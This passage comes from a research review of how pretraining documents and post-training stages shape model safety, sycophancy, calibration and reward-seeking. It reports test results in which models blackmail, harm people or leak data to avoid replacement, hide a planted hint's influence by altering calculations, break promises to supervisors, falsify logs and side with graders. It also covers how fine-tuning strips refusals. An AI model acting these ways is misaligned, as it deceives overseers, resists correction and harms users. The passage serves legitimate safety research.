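| Added text | accounts of AIs in the test scenarios | the same collection | first-person reflections on web documents |
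| Amount | 5.5 billion tokens, or 0.5 billion if late | 0.34 billion tokens | about 2.7 billion tokens |
| When added | throughout, in midtraining or after it | after pretraining | throughout, in midtraining or both |
| Post-training | SFT and DPO, with some safety data | SFT and RLVR, without safety data | SFT with matching reflections |
| Distance of tests | mostly near | near to far | near to moderate |
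| Lasting effect | large for aligned text | clear only on near tests | clear for early reflections |

Much of the difference between the first two studies comes from how far their tests are from the training documents. Their results agree on the questions closest to the documents, and the personality results in *Alignment Pretraining* also suggest that the effects are weaker on tests further from them. The dilemmas that Minder and colleagues used were new to their models, but choosing between two described actions is still much closer to the training text than carrying out a long task with tools.

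Timing could also explain part of the disagreement, since OpenAI added its documents late and late reflections did not help in the dilemmas, although late documents have worked in other experiments, even on tests quite unlike the documents. In Anthropic's work, Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on documents about the company's constitution and on stories about admirable AIs, none of them written for the test. The model's blackmail rate in a simulated office fell from 65 to 19 per cent. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the benefit of constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning.

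The content of the documents may matter more. Anthropic's documents explained the principles behind good behaviour at length, whereas the Geodesic team's described what an AI did in a particular scenario. In small-scale tests by Minder and colleagues, third-person reflections did little or nothing to improve how well models followed the constitution. This might be another reason accounts of other AIs have limited influence on an assistant, although nobody has compared the two kinds of text within OpenAI's pipeline.

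Post-training is probably the most important difference. Kutasov and colleagues used reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour, so it reinforced what the documents taught, while OpenAI's did not. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) also found that documents and later examples work best together. They trained Qwen models on 41 million tokens explaining a set of principles, then on conversations that followed those principles. In tests where a model could harm people or leak data to avoid replacement, misaligned behaviour fell from 68 to 5 per cent in one model and from 54 to 7 per cent in another. Neither the documents nor the conversations alone reduced it nearly as much.

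Some of this advantage can fade with more post-training. For one of the two models, the version without the documents caught up when Li and colleagues trained on up to 80,000 conversations that included reasoning. Both versions had almost stopped misbehaving by then, so a harder test might still have shown a difference between them.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when post-training conflicts with the documents. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter for assigning crews to trading ships. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. In later cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. Replacing 164 of the fine-tuning examples with ones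 that favoured the lower price cut this to 13 per cent.

In conversation, however, the two fine-tuned models discussed and endorsed the charter at about the same rate. An evaluator who only asked about their values would have missed a 77-point difference in their behavior, so here too the choice of test can matter as much as the training stage.

The documents' effect also depended on the type of post-training. In a different model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points after SFT, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. The version that reasoned before answering often considered the charter's rules, sometimes quoting them word for word, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. Baines and colleagues used a simple invented task and mostly one run per condition, so the exact numbers may not carry over to real assistants. Still, the results are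 consistent with the idea that documents help most when post-training leaves several interpretations open, and that later examples can easily override the documents' effect.

Repeating OpenAI's experiment with and without safety training, using the same documents and tests, would settle the disagreement more directly. If the documents affected results on distant tests only with safety training, post-training would be the main explanation. If they had no effect on those tests in either version, the content or timing of the documents would be more likely causes.

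### Later experiments with misaligned documents

Two later studies offer evidence on whether descriptions of bad behaviour can make a finished model safer. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) is by O'Brien, Young and colleagues, including members of the Geodesic team. They midtrained a 120-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens of text about AIs that misbehave in a specially marked context and behave well everywhere else. They then fine-tuned the model to give dangerous advice in that context and tested it elsewhere.

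The rate of dangerous advice was 21 per cent, compared with 49 per cent for a model with the same fine-tuning and system prompts but without the special midtraining. On broader tests of misalignment, the rates were 17 and 41 per cent. But the method did not work reliably in models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters, and a simpler method that used only a prompt during fine-tuning prevented dangerous advice better. The documents also stated that the bad behaviour belonged to one context, which the original misaligned documents did not. The study therefore shows that accounts of misbehaviour can help when a model learns from them that the misbehaviour belongs to a particular context, but it does not confirm the reversal.

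Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, used the Geodesic team's misaligned documents after post-training. They trained Qwen3-32B, an already finished model, on these documents and placed it in a simulated fishery with four unmodified copies. The group had to avoid overfishing for 12 months. Groups made up entirely of unmodified copies always succeeded, but only 5 of the 15 groups with the retrained model did. A fishery is far from the scenarios in the documents, so their influence can reach distant tests when little training follows. (The researchers gave every model only 100 steps of reinforcement learning afterwards, to reduce formatting errors.)

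In the same study, a model trained on documents about people using AI to help others did little harm, and 14 of its 15 groups succeeded. This makes it less likely that retraining on any large set of synthetic documents explains the worse performance, although Kumar and colleagues did not test the matching documents about aligned AIs.

Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison that produced the original reversal, with misaligned documents throughout pretraining and several runs of each model. Until someone does, the result supports testing finished models as well as base models, but it is a poor reason to add misaligned documents to pretraining data, especially since aligned documents gave a safer model at both stages in the original experiment.

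## Tracing a behaviour to the stage that produced it

Researchers often find an unwanted behaviour in a finished model, such as flattery or overconfidence, and have to work backwards to learn whether it came from pretraining, training on human preferences or reinforcement learning. In experiments that add documents to pretraining, by contrast, they start with a known cause and measure its effects at later stages.

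A finished model's score cannot show which training stage produced a behaviour. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models side with a user who has described their own beliefs and then asks a question with two possible answers. A neutral model would side with the user half the time. By the end of training, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B (an open model built on Llama 3.1) both did so 93.5 per cent of the time, but their rates had changed differently during training.

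| Model | Base | Change in SFT | Change in DPO | Change in RLVR | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | +8.0 | +2.2 | +11.7 | 93.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | +12.7 | +7.2 | +1.5 | 93.5 |

More than half of OLMo 3's increase came during RLVR, a stage that added almost nothing in Tülu 3.

### What matched checkpoints can show

A table like this requires matched checkpoints, meaning models saved after successive stages of one pipeline and tested in the same way. If researchers compare one company's base model with another company's assistant, the effect of post-training is hard to separate from the effects of differences in size and pretraining data.

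Early studies disagreed about whether sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is already present in pretrained models. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) write that Perez and colleagues (2022) found large pretrained models already agreeing with users' opinions, and that training on human feedback neither added to this nor removed it. In 2023 the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist ran one of the same tests on OpenAI's models and published the results as *openai base models are not sycophantic at any size*. Two base models, davinci and davinci-002, sided with the user 53.7 and 53.5 per cent of the time. In an earlier run, text-davinci-003, a later model trained on human feedback, did so 93 per cent of the time.

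Both findings could be right, since Perez and colleagues tested Anthropic's models. Their model with "zero steps" of human-feedback training also might not have been a pure base model, because Anthropic's pipeline at the time could include an earlier step that fine-tuned the model to behave as if it had just read 14 conversations with a polite, helpful assistant.

Even matched checkpoints show only the stage at which a behaviour appeared. To find the cause, researchers have to repeat that stage, changing only one part of it.

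### When a base model fails the format

Incoherent replies from a base model can hide a behaviour, just as they can inflate an attack success rate. Suppose only 30 per cent of a base model's replies to chat prompts make sense, and 60 per cent of those are sycophantic. If researchers count the incoherent replies as not sycophantic, they will report a rate of 18 per cent. If the post-trained assistant has the same tendency but always makes sense, it will score 60 per cent, and post-training would appear to have more than tripled sycophancy.

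The error can also go the other way. In a 2026 case study of OLMo 3, Arav Dhoot planted a wrong answer as a hint in a block of metadata beside each of 100 exam questions. He measured how often the model gave the planted answer and, when it did, how often its written reasoning hid the hint's influence. He used only questions that the model could usually answer without the hint, and sampled 20 answers per question at each stage.

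The base model followed the hint about one time in ten and had the highest concealment rate of any stage. But Dhoot found that 85 per cent of the answers counted as concealment were very long texts that often just repeated the question. Another 9 per cent gave the answer before the reasoning, and 6 per cent contained no reasoning. The model could not produce reasoning that the test could sensibly grade, even though the prompt was a page of worked solutions, which suits a base model better than a chat does.

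The later stages are easier to compare. After SFT, the model followed the hint nearly twice as often as the base model did, but it concealed this in only 43 per cent of those cases, often pointing out the mismatch before giving the planted answer. After DPO, it followed the hint slightly less often and concealed this in more than half of those cases. In some of these answers, it changed a constant or dropped a minus sign so that the calculation led to the planted answer. RLVR lowered hint-following further and left the concealment rate about the same.

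Concealment is measured here as a share of the hints a model follows, so it can rise while hidden influence becomes rarer across all answers. If a model follows 20 per cent of hints and conceals 43 per cent of those, 8.6 per cent of all its answers have a hidden influence. If it follows 10 per cent and conceals 55 per cent of those, the figure is 5.5 per cent. A study that traces concealment across stages should report both the concealment rate and the share of all answers with a hidden influence. Dhoot found a similar pattern on a second, smaller set of questions, but the study covers one model family and one kind of hint.

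Researchers have several ways to reduce the format problem. Yang and colleagues discarded incoherent replies when testing base models for flattery in personal advice. Nostalgebraist reran the opinion test with a prompt ending "I believe the best answer is", and davinci's agreement rose only from 53.7 to 56.7 per cent. Yao and colleagues read the probabilities of the answer letters directly and ran every model with and without a chat template, the markup that separates the user's messages from the assistant's. The template neither created nor removed the behaviours they studied. They still had to exclude the OLMo 2 base model from their conversation test because it stopped giving letter answers in the second turn.

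### Two kinds of sycophancy

Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five model families and found that "sycophancy" covers two behaviours with different origins. One is deferring to a claim in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B". The other is giving up an answer when the user objects to it.

They also separated how far a claim moves a model from how firmly the model held its answer. A model's lead is

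log p(its own answer) − log p(the suggested answer),

measured without any suggestion. The push is the amount by which a suggestion shrinks this lead. A model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Suppose a base model has a lead of 1 and a finished model a lead of 4, and a suggestion pushes them by 1.5 and 3. Only the base model switches, although the suggestion moved the finished model twice as far.

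Post-training made the typical lead between 2 and 20 times larger, so researchers who counted only changed answers could conclude that it had made a model less deferential when it had only made the model more certain. Measured by push, every base model was already deferential, and a professor's claim moved each one more than a claim from a stranger who is usually wrong. Yao and colleagues made ten such comparisons on each of four datasets for five pairs of base and released models. The direction was the same for both models in a pair in 196 of the 200 cases.

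Models mostly began giving in to objections after pretraining. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models that could be tested rarely gave up a correct answer, though one of them did give up some in which it had low confidence. Every post-trained checkpoint gave up answers more often than its base model did. In Tülu 3, the behaviour was strongest after SFT, and DPO then reduced it, whereas in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage.

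Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, reached a different conclusion with 741 checkpoints from 30 model families and variants. They wrote the assistant's first verdict on a moral question themselves, then had the user either disagree or make a neutral remark. Their measure is

P(verdict changes | disagreement) − P(verdict changes | neutral remark).

In most cases this was well above zero before post-training, and post-training typically changed it by about 11 points, in either direction.

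The neutral remark is an important control. At the end of its first pretraining stage, OLMo 3 7B changed its verdict 46 per cent of the time after the neutral remark alone. Yang and colleagues had no such control when they found that base models dropped 59 to 78 per cent of their correct answers under pressure, so those figures probably include many answers that would have changed without pressure.

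Midtraining may explain part of the disagreement about base models. In OLMo 3 7B, the effect of a user's contrary opinion rose from 24 to 59 points within the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, when data containing instructions was added. In Apertus 8B, the effect stayed low until SFT, which raised it from 10 to 27 points. A behaviour found in a base model may therefore come from assistant-style data added shortly before the model was finished. Such data could also explain why the newer base models that Yang and colleagues tested sided with the user about 72 per cent of the time, while OpenAI's older ones were close to neutral, but nobody has tested that explanation.

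### Whether preference training is to blame

Across three sycophancy tests and three model families, Yang and colleagues found that preference training raised the score in only four of nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. They dispute the view of many researchers that preference training causes sycophancy because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect in one of the same models, OLMo 3 7B. The researchers asked it 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged its answers in 11 ways. It switched to a wrong answer 12 per cent of the time after SFT and 32 per cent after DPO. On Yang and colleagues' test of giving in to rebuttals, which used open questions in mathematics and medicine, DPO raised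 the model's rate only from 60.5 to 63.8 per cent. The choice of test can therefore change which stage researchers identify as the source of the behaviour.

Blank and colleagues repeated the DPO stage with different data. In half of the original preference pairs, a large model, Qwen3-32B, had written the preferred answer and a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, the rejected answer. The large model gave in to challenges 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training on these pairs alone produced a model that gave in 35 per cent of the time, and swapping the preferred and rejected answers reduced this to 0.6 per cent. Across 15 pairs of teacher models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' rates explained 76 per cent of the variation in the student's rate.

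Almost none of the training examples showed a user objecting to an answer, and the few that did contained no sycophantic agreement. The student apparently learned from small differences in style across the whole dataset. Tülu 3's official DPO stage, which used answers from many models, slightly lowered sycophancy. When Blank and colleagues replaced its data with pairs from the same two Qwen models, the rate more than doubled. Preference training can therefore cause sycophancy, depending on which models wrote the answers.

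These experiments also weaken Yang and colleagues' argument that SFT exposed models to more sycophancy than preference training did. The team scored the training data by how strongly it activated a direction associated with sycophancy inside each model. SFT and preference data scored about the same per example, and models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples. But DPO learns from the difference between two answers, which an average over the dataset does not capture. When Blank and colleagues used the preferred answers for SFT instead, sycophancy rose by less than half as much as with DPO.

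Two models can give in to pressure equally often but on different questions. Huang and Cai tried to predict which questions a finished model gives in on, starting from its answers without pressure. For Tülu 3 8B, adding its own DPO checkpoint as a predictor removed 85 per cent of the remaining error, while adding a model trained from the same base by another route removed only 19 per cent. Across the six finished models they compared this way, adding the base model removed at most 15 per cent. An auditor can learn from a base model roughly how prone its descendants may be to giving in, but very little about which questions they will give in on.

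### Calibration

A well-calibrated model is right about 70 per cent of the time when it is 70 per cent confident. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) notes that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) documented worse calibration after post-training. That comparison did not show how much of the change came from training and how much from the chat format.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the two. They tested six models on MMLU as base models, as finished models with the same plain prompt, and as finished models with a chat template. To measure calibration, they sorted predictions into ten bands by confidence and computed

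ECE = Σ (share of predictions in the band) × |accuracy in the band − average confidence in the band|.

The table gives this expected calibration error in percentage points, where lower is better.

| Model | Base, plain prompt | Finished, plain prompt | Finished, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.64 | 11.76 | 16.66 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.72 | 7.96 | 10.87 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.25 | 23.95 | 24.15 |
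| Qwen3 30B | 3.97 | 11.34 | 13.73 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.19 | 38.35 | 42.14 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.28 | 22.26 | 24.53 |

On average, post-training added 13.1 points and the chat template another 2.7, so most of the damage came from post-training. The format has a larger effect when researchers ask a model to state its confidence in words. On average, models then stated about 27 points more confidence in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's.

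In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain why pretraining should produce calibrated models. If a model assigns a 70 per cent probability to an answer that is right only 60 per cent of the time, its expected loss is 0.696. Lowering the probability to 60 per cent would reduce the loss to 0.673. Pretraining should find such easy improvements if the model can predict how likely it is to give each answer. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers does not push the model towards calibration in this way.

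In one study, base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step first. Researchers who compare a base model's direct answers with a finished model's reasoned ones could therefore mistake an effect of reasoning for an effect of post-training.

Post-training does not always harm calibration, and its effect varies with the method. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares copies of one already finished 4-billion-parameter model trained on identical data with SFT, reinforcement learning or DPO. The chance that a correct answer received higher confidence than a wrong one was 88 per cent after SFT, 81 after reinforcement learning and 79 after DPO. The training data covered the test tasks and included practice in judging answers, so ordinary SFT may do worse. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) reports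 that instruction tuning generally weakened calibration, and that a uniform, machine-written dataset did more harm than a varied one written by volunteers.

### Preferences that outlast the stage that taught them

A stage can also leave a preference that later training fails to remove. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, created preferences deliberately so that they would know the source. They took survey questions on which the majority answers of two groups differed, such as Democrats and Republicans, and trained three base models on mixtures containing from 0 to 100 per cent of one group's answers. Some models received only SFT, and others went on to DPO, GRPO or both, in either order. The score was

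(answers matching group 1) / (answers matching group 1 or group 2),

so 0.5 means no preference between the groups.

On questions that the training data covered, the models ended up more one-sided than their data. For example, if 70 per cent of the answers came from one group, the model agreed with that group more than 70 per cent of the time. The effect was weakest when GRPO came last and stronger when DPO did, so the order of the stages matters. Letting the models reason before answering also reduced the effect.

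Liu and colleagues then tried to remove preferences that a first round of SFT had created in Llama 3.1 8B. A second round of SFT on roughly balanced data brought every model back to about 0.5. DPO on balanced data changed those preferences little, and in some training paths that included GRPO, no data mixture restored balance. A finished model's preference may therefore come from its last training stage or a much earlier one, and the last stage's data alone will not show which.

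A preference's training history affected how stable it was. Models that leaned Republican after both the first and last training stages changed their answers less often than models that were neutral at first and leaned Republican only at the end. This was true for all five methods the researchers used to shift the models, whether the method altered prompts, activations or weights.

A behaviour can even originate in another model. When Liu and colleagues used the trained models as teachers, the student models picked up the teachers' preferences from data that contained no explicit opinion questions. Developers often use stronger models to write SFT data, and those models have usually had preference training. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the sycophancy they trace to SFT could have come from the preference training of the models that wrote the data.

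### Reward-seeking during reinforcement learning

Some behaviours are invisible in ordinary tests at every stage. A model that does what its developers want and one that does whatever it expects the grading program to reward will act alike as long as the two agree. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, forced the two apart by changing what the model believed. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on synthetic documents stating that the grader rewards some behaviour and another party opposes it, and a second copy on documents with the roles swapped. If R₁ and R₂ are the rates of the behaviour in the two copies, the measure is

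log(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − log(R₂ / (1 − R₂)).

A positive value means the model sides with the grader. The researchers tested the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, and it mostly identified the right party.

They applied it to four checkpoints from one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three harmless choices of coding style, six pairs of parties and two directions. On average across 14 coding tests, the later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the results changed little between checkpoints. This makes it less likely that the later checkpoints had simply become better at absorbing documents.

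In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The late checkpoint broke it 87 per cent of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and 9 per cent of the time when they said that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished. For an early checkpoint, the rates were 40 and 24 per cent. On the scale above, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. A second test, on falsifying logs, gave a similar result, but on two of the four main coding tests there was mixed evidence that the later checkpoint sided with the grader more often.

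The checkpoints come from one run without safety training, so the increase is good evidence that continued reinforcement learning made this model more sensitive to its grader. It doesn't show how sensitive the model was before reinforcement learning began, or whether safety training would have removed the effect. Models that others had trained to cheat on tests provide further evidence. This training raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style from 33 to 86 points in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

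### What carries over inside the model

Researchers can also compare a model's internal representations before and after post-training. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li et al., 2025) located factual knowledge by copying activations from a true statement into a false one and checking where this changed whether the model judged the statement true. These locations were almost the same in the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, with correlations of at least 0.98 across seven datasets. Activations copied from the base model usually worked in the post-trained one, but those copied from the post-trained model often failed in the base model, so post-training had kept the old representations and added new ones.

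The direction that separates true statements from false ones also carried over from the base model to the finished model. A simple classifier trained on the base model's activations was about as accurate on the finished model as one trained on the finished model itself, differing by less than 4 points on six datasets.

Du and colleagues tested how removing different refusal directions from the finished model's activations affected its refusal of harmful requests. The model originally refused 98 per cent of them. Removing its own refusal direction lowered the rate to 1 per cent, while removing the direction found in the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) model lowered it to 36 per cent, and removing the base model's lowered it only to 95 per cent. These results suggest that SFT built much of the refusal mechanism and that later stages changed it further. Du and colleagues could not explain the change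 in confidence, because the neurons known to regulate it were largely the same before and after post-training.

A representation can exist long before it affects behaviour. Yao and colleagues cite *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) as evidence that a sycophancy direction appears very early in OLMo 3's pretraining and remains in the finished model. But Huang and Cai found that OLMo 3's tendency to give in rose sharply only at midtraining. Finding the direction in an early checkpoint shows that the model can represent sycophancy, but researchers need a behavioural test to learn when the model starts to behave sycophantically.

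## Safety after further fine-tuning

A model that refuses almost every harmful request at release can comply with many of them after a customer fine-tunes it on school mathematics. Two models that look equally safe at release can differ greatly in safety after the same fine-tuning. Tests at release can therefore miss a difference that matters to anyone who customises the model.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) reported this problem early on in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, when Meta was already publishing the weights of its Llama models and OpenAI was letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo. They found that harmless, commonly used datasets weakened safety training, though less than harmful examples did. They concluded that even a model that is perfectly safe at release may not stay safe after customisation.

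### Why safety training can be shallow

A leading explanation is that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue this in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, which studied base and finished versions of Llama 2 and Gemma. Once an answer begins with "I'm sorry, but", even a base model would probably continue with a refusal, so training can reach a low attack success rate by changing little more than the opening.

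The chance of a harmful answer is roughly

P(harmful answer) = P(compliant opening) × P(harmful continuation | compliant opening).

Suppose safety training lowers the first factor to 0.01 and leaves the second at 0.8, so the model gives a harmful answer 0.8 per cent of the time. If fine-tuning on mathematics then gets the model used to answering straight away and raises the first factor to 0.2, the rate rises to 16 per cent. If safety training had also lowered the second factor to 0.1, the same fine-tuning would have raised the rate to only 2 per cent.

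The second factor stays high because the model keeps its underlying abilities. *Deep Ignorance* quotes Jain and colleagues (2023), who describe fine-tuning as adding a thin "wrapper" over a model's existing abilities.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how strongly safety training suppressed each token in 200 unsafe answers, to see how far into an answer the effect reaches. Between positions 20 and 100, the average suppression was 3.3 after ordinary DPO and 9.0 after a version of DPO that presented the training data in stages. The models trained in stages were also better at resisting attacks that supply the opening of an answer, as expected if suppressing later tokens protects against such attacks.

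Depth in tokens is probably only part of the reason safety training is easy to undo. *Beyond Safe Data* cites evidence that refusal depends on a small fraction of a model's neurons, and a theory that fine-tuned models tend to revert towards their pretraining behaviour because the safety dataset is so much smaller than the pretraining data. Both would have the same effect.

### Building safety into pretraining

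If safety training is fragile because it comes late and changes little, teaching safety during pretraining might make it last. Maini, Goyal and colleagues tested this in *Safety Pretraining* (2025) with 1.7-billion-parameter models. They scored web documents for harmfulness from 0 to 5. A language model rewrote documents that scored 1 to 3 to explain the risks, and turned those that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. It then rewrote the dialogues as educational articles about why the requests were wrong.

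The researchers also inserted a warning token at random places in harmful passages. This allowed them to generate text with SafeBeam, a method that keeps several partial answers at once. At each step, SafeBeam extends these answers, computes how likely the warning token is to come next in each, discards the half where it is most likely, and keeps the most probable answers from the rest.

The base model had an attack success rate of 44 per cent after standard pretraining and 11 per cent after safety pretraining. All the models then went through the same instruction tuning, which included refusals, and Maini and colleagues describe the resulting rates as near zero for every model. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, the standard model's rate nearly quadrupled to 38.8 per cent, which implies an earlier rate of about 10 per cent, higher than "near zero" suggests. The large difference between the base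 models nearly vanished after instruction tuning and returned after further fine-tuning, much as the advantage from leaked test questions did.

The researchers also added the parts of their method one at a time.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|
| All web text, unchanged | 38.8 |
| Only the safest documents | 43.8 |
| Safest documents and rewritten risky ones | 33.6 |
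| The same, with refusal dialogues | 25.1 |
| The same, with educational articles | 20.0 |
| The same, with warning tokens and SafeBeam | about 8 |

Training on only the safest documents gave a worse result than no filtering, which fits the evidence that models need some exposure to toxic text to learn to avoid it. The timing of the warning tokens also mattered. When the researchers added them only during instruction tuning, the rate after fine-tuning on GSM8K was about 30 per cent.

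A model could get a low attack success rate by refusing anything that sounds sensitive. To check for this, Maini and colleagues gave the models 300 harmless requests on sensitive subjects and found that safety pretraining did not make them refuse more often.

### When to start

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the same data and model size to study timing. They pretrained four models on 600 billion tokens each, starting with only safe documents and adding the rewritten texts, refusals and warning tokens after 0, 20, 60 or 100 per cent of pretraining, so the last model never saw the added material at this stage. All four then received the same instruction tuning, which included some safety examples, and one pass through GSM8K.

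The researchers generated answers with SafeBeam and with ordinary sampling, in which the model picks each token at random from the ten most likely ones, in proportion to their probabilities. The table shows which start times gave the lowest attack success rates.

| Test | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After GSM8K | about 20% | 0% |
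| GCG attack | little difference | 20% or 60% |

With ordinary sampling, the model pretrained only on safe documents was the least safe of the four base models, so a developer who chose a model by the safety of its pretraining data would have picked the worst one.

The best start time depended more on how the model generated its answers than on the training stage. With SafeBeam, starting at 0 per cent was best at every stage, probably because it gave the model the most time to learn what the warning token means. But this result reversed under attack by GCG, which searches for text that makes a model comply, so even a developer committed to SafeBeam would have to decide which threat matters more.

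With ordinary sampling, the best start time after fine-tuning on GSM8K is less clear than the table suggests. Sam and colleagues give it as about 20 per cent in one place, 0 or 20 per cent in another, and 20 to 60 per cent in a third. Only 20 per cent appears in all three, and it was also among the best start times at the two earlier stages.

They suggest that a model may learn safety more deeply once it has a general grasp of language. They also found that starting safety training earlier made it easier to distinguish safe from harmful texts using the model's activations. But the model with the clearest separation was not the safest under ordinary sampling. A clear internal representation of harm seems to help most when a method uses it, as SafeBeam does and as activation steering did in the 4chan experiment.

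A later start also means less safety material. The model that started at 0 per cent trained on the modified data for all 600 billion tokens, and the one that started at 60 per cent for 240 billion. Sam and colleagues note that more material did not consistently make a model safer, so quantity alone cannot explain the results. But the variation they report comes from sampling each model five times and doesn't cover differences between pretraining runs, so small differences between start times are weak evidence.

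### When the provider does not control the fine-tuning

Some of the protection from pretraining depends on what happens during customisation. In *Beyond Safe Data*, three 1.7-billion-parameter models, including the one released by Maini and colleagues, had attack success rates near zero on direct harmful requests. The model pretrained with safety reflections stayed near zero after harmless fine-tuning, helped by two measures that the researchers assumed a company offering fine-tuning as a service would take. The company would mix about 30 of its own post-training examples into the customer's data and prompt the model to begin every answer with a reflection.

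Without these two measures, the attack success rate was 20.75 per cent instead of 0 after harmless fine-tuning, and 79.5 per cent instead of 7 after fine-tuning on harmful examples. Someone who downloads a model's weights can skip both measures, so the higher figures are the relevant ones for an openly released model.

The same experiments included a model that learned the reflections only in post-training. With the two measures in place, it too stayed safe after harmless fine-tuning, and pretraining on the reflections helped only when the fine-tuning data were harmful. A good post-training method might therefore be enough for a company that controls the fine-tuning service and screens out harmful data.

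### Transferring safety from one model to another

Pretraining a model again to make it safer is very expensive. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, reported a way to transfer the safety that one model learned in pretraining to another. They used the safety-pretrained model from Maini and colleagues as a teacher. The student, an ordinary model, writes its own answers to prompts from the safety data, and the teacher gives its probabilities for the next token at every position. Training minimises

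Σₗ Σᵥ pₗ(v) log( pₗ(v) / qₗ(v) ),

where pₗ(v) and qₗ(v) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to token v at position l. The sum is zero when the two agree everywhere. This loss had a weight of 70 per cent, and ordinary SFT on instructions and refusals made up the rest.

Because the student writes the answers, the teacher can correct it at points that a safer model would never reach, such as halfway through a harmful reply. If shallow training is the problem, this should help. The table gives attack success rates averaged over four sets of harmful requests, and accuracy averaged over four tests of general ability. The models in all but the first row started from the public model SmolLM2-1.7B.

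| Model | Before GSM8K | After GSM8K | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-pretrained, then post-trained | 0.16 | 0.80 | 27.4 |
| Ordinary safety post-training | 2.58 | 14.16 | 48.0 |
| Student corrected on its own answers | 0.16 | 5.16 | 48.2 |
| Student trained on the teacher's answers | 0.31 | 15.47 | 46.5 |
| Own answers, but a post-trained teacher | 1.78 | 15.82 | 48.1 |

Before fine-tuning on GSM8K, the student trained on the teacher's answers looked almost as safe as the student corrected on its own answers. After fine-tuning, its attack success rate was three times the other student's. It was also slightly higher than that of the model with ordinary safety post-training, though it had been lower before. This reversal may be noise, since the gaps were only 2.3 and 1.3 points, but the 10-point difference between the two students is much larger.

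Shang and colleagues also looked at places where the original model would write certain harmful words. Ordinary safety post-training hardly changed the probability of those words, but correcting the student on its own answers lowered it sharply. This directly supports the idea that ordinary safety training leaves the later part of a harmful answer intact.

Most of the gap in general ability in the table probably comes from differences between the two pretraining runs other than the safety material. Shang and colleagues read the table as showing that safety pretraining greatly reduces general ability. But in the original experiment, the model that Maini and colleagues pretrained with the safety material scored 28.8 per cent on MMLU, and their comparison model, pretrained on unchanged web text, scored only 27.4. SmolLM2 scored nearly 50 in the newer tests.

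The safety figures also disagree between the papers, although both used the same four sets of requests. Shang and colleagues measured 0.8 per cent for the safety-pretrained model after fine-tuning on GSM8K, whereas Maini and colleagues reported about 8 per cent with SafeBeam and 20 per cent for the version without warning tokens. Differences in the fine-tuning or in the exact model tested might explain the gap, but the rates are safer to compare within a paper than between papers.

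The transfer worked less well for larger students from another model family. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, Llama 3 8B had an attack success rate of 11.9 per cent with the transfer and 16.7 per cent with ordinary safety post-training, although the two rates had differed by at most 0.1 percentage points before. Both versions of a model that also processes images started at 0 per cent, and fine-tuning on science questions raised the rate to 8.8 per cent with the transfer and 33.3 per cent without it.

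Enough harmful data can still remove the protection. When 10 per cent of the fine-tuning examples were harmful, the student corrected on its own answers complied with 51.0 per cent of a separate set of harmful requests, compared with 57.4 per cent for the model given ordinary post-training. When 20 per cent or more were harmful, the two models complied at about the same rate, while the teacher remained much safer.

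### Hazardous knowledge

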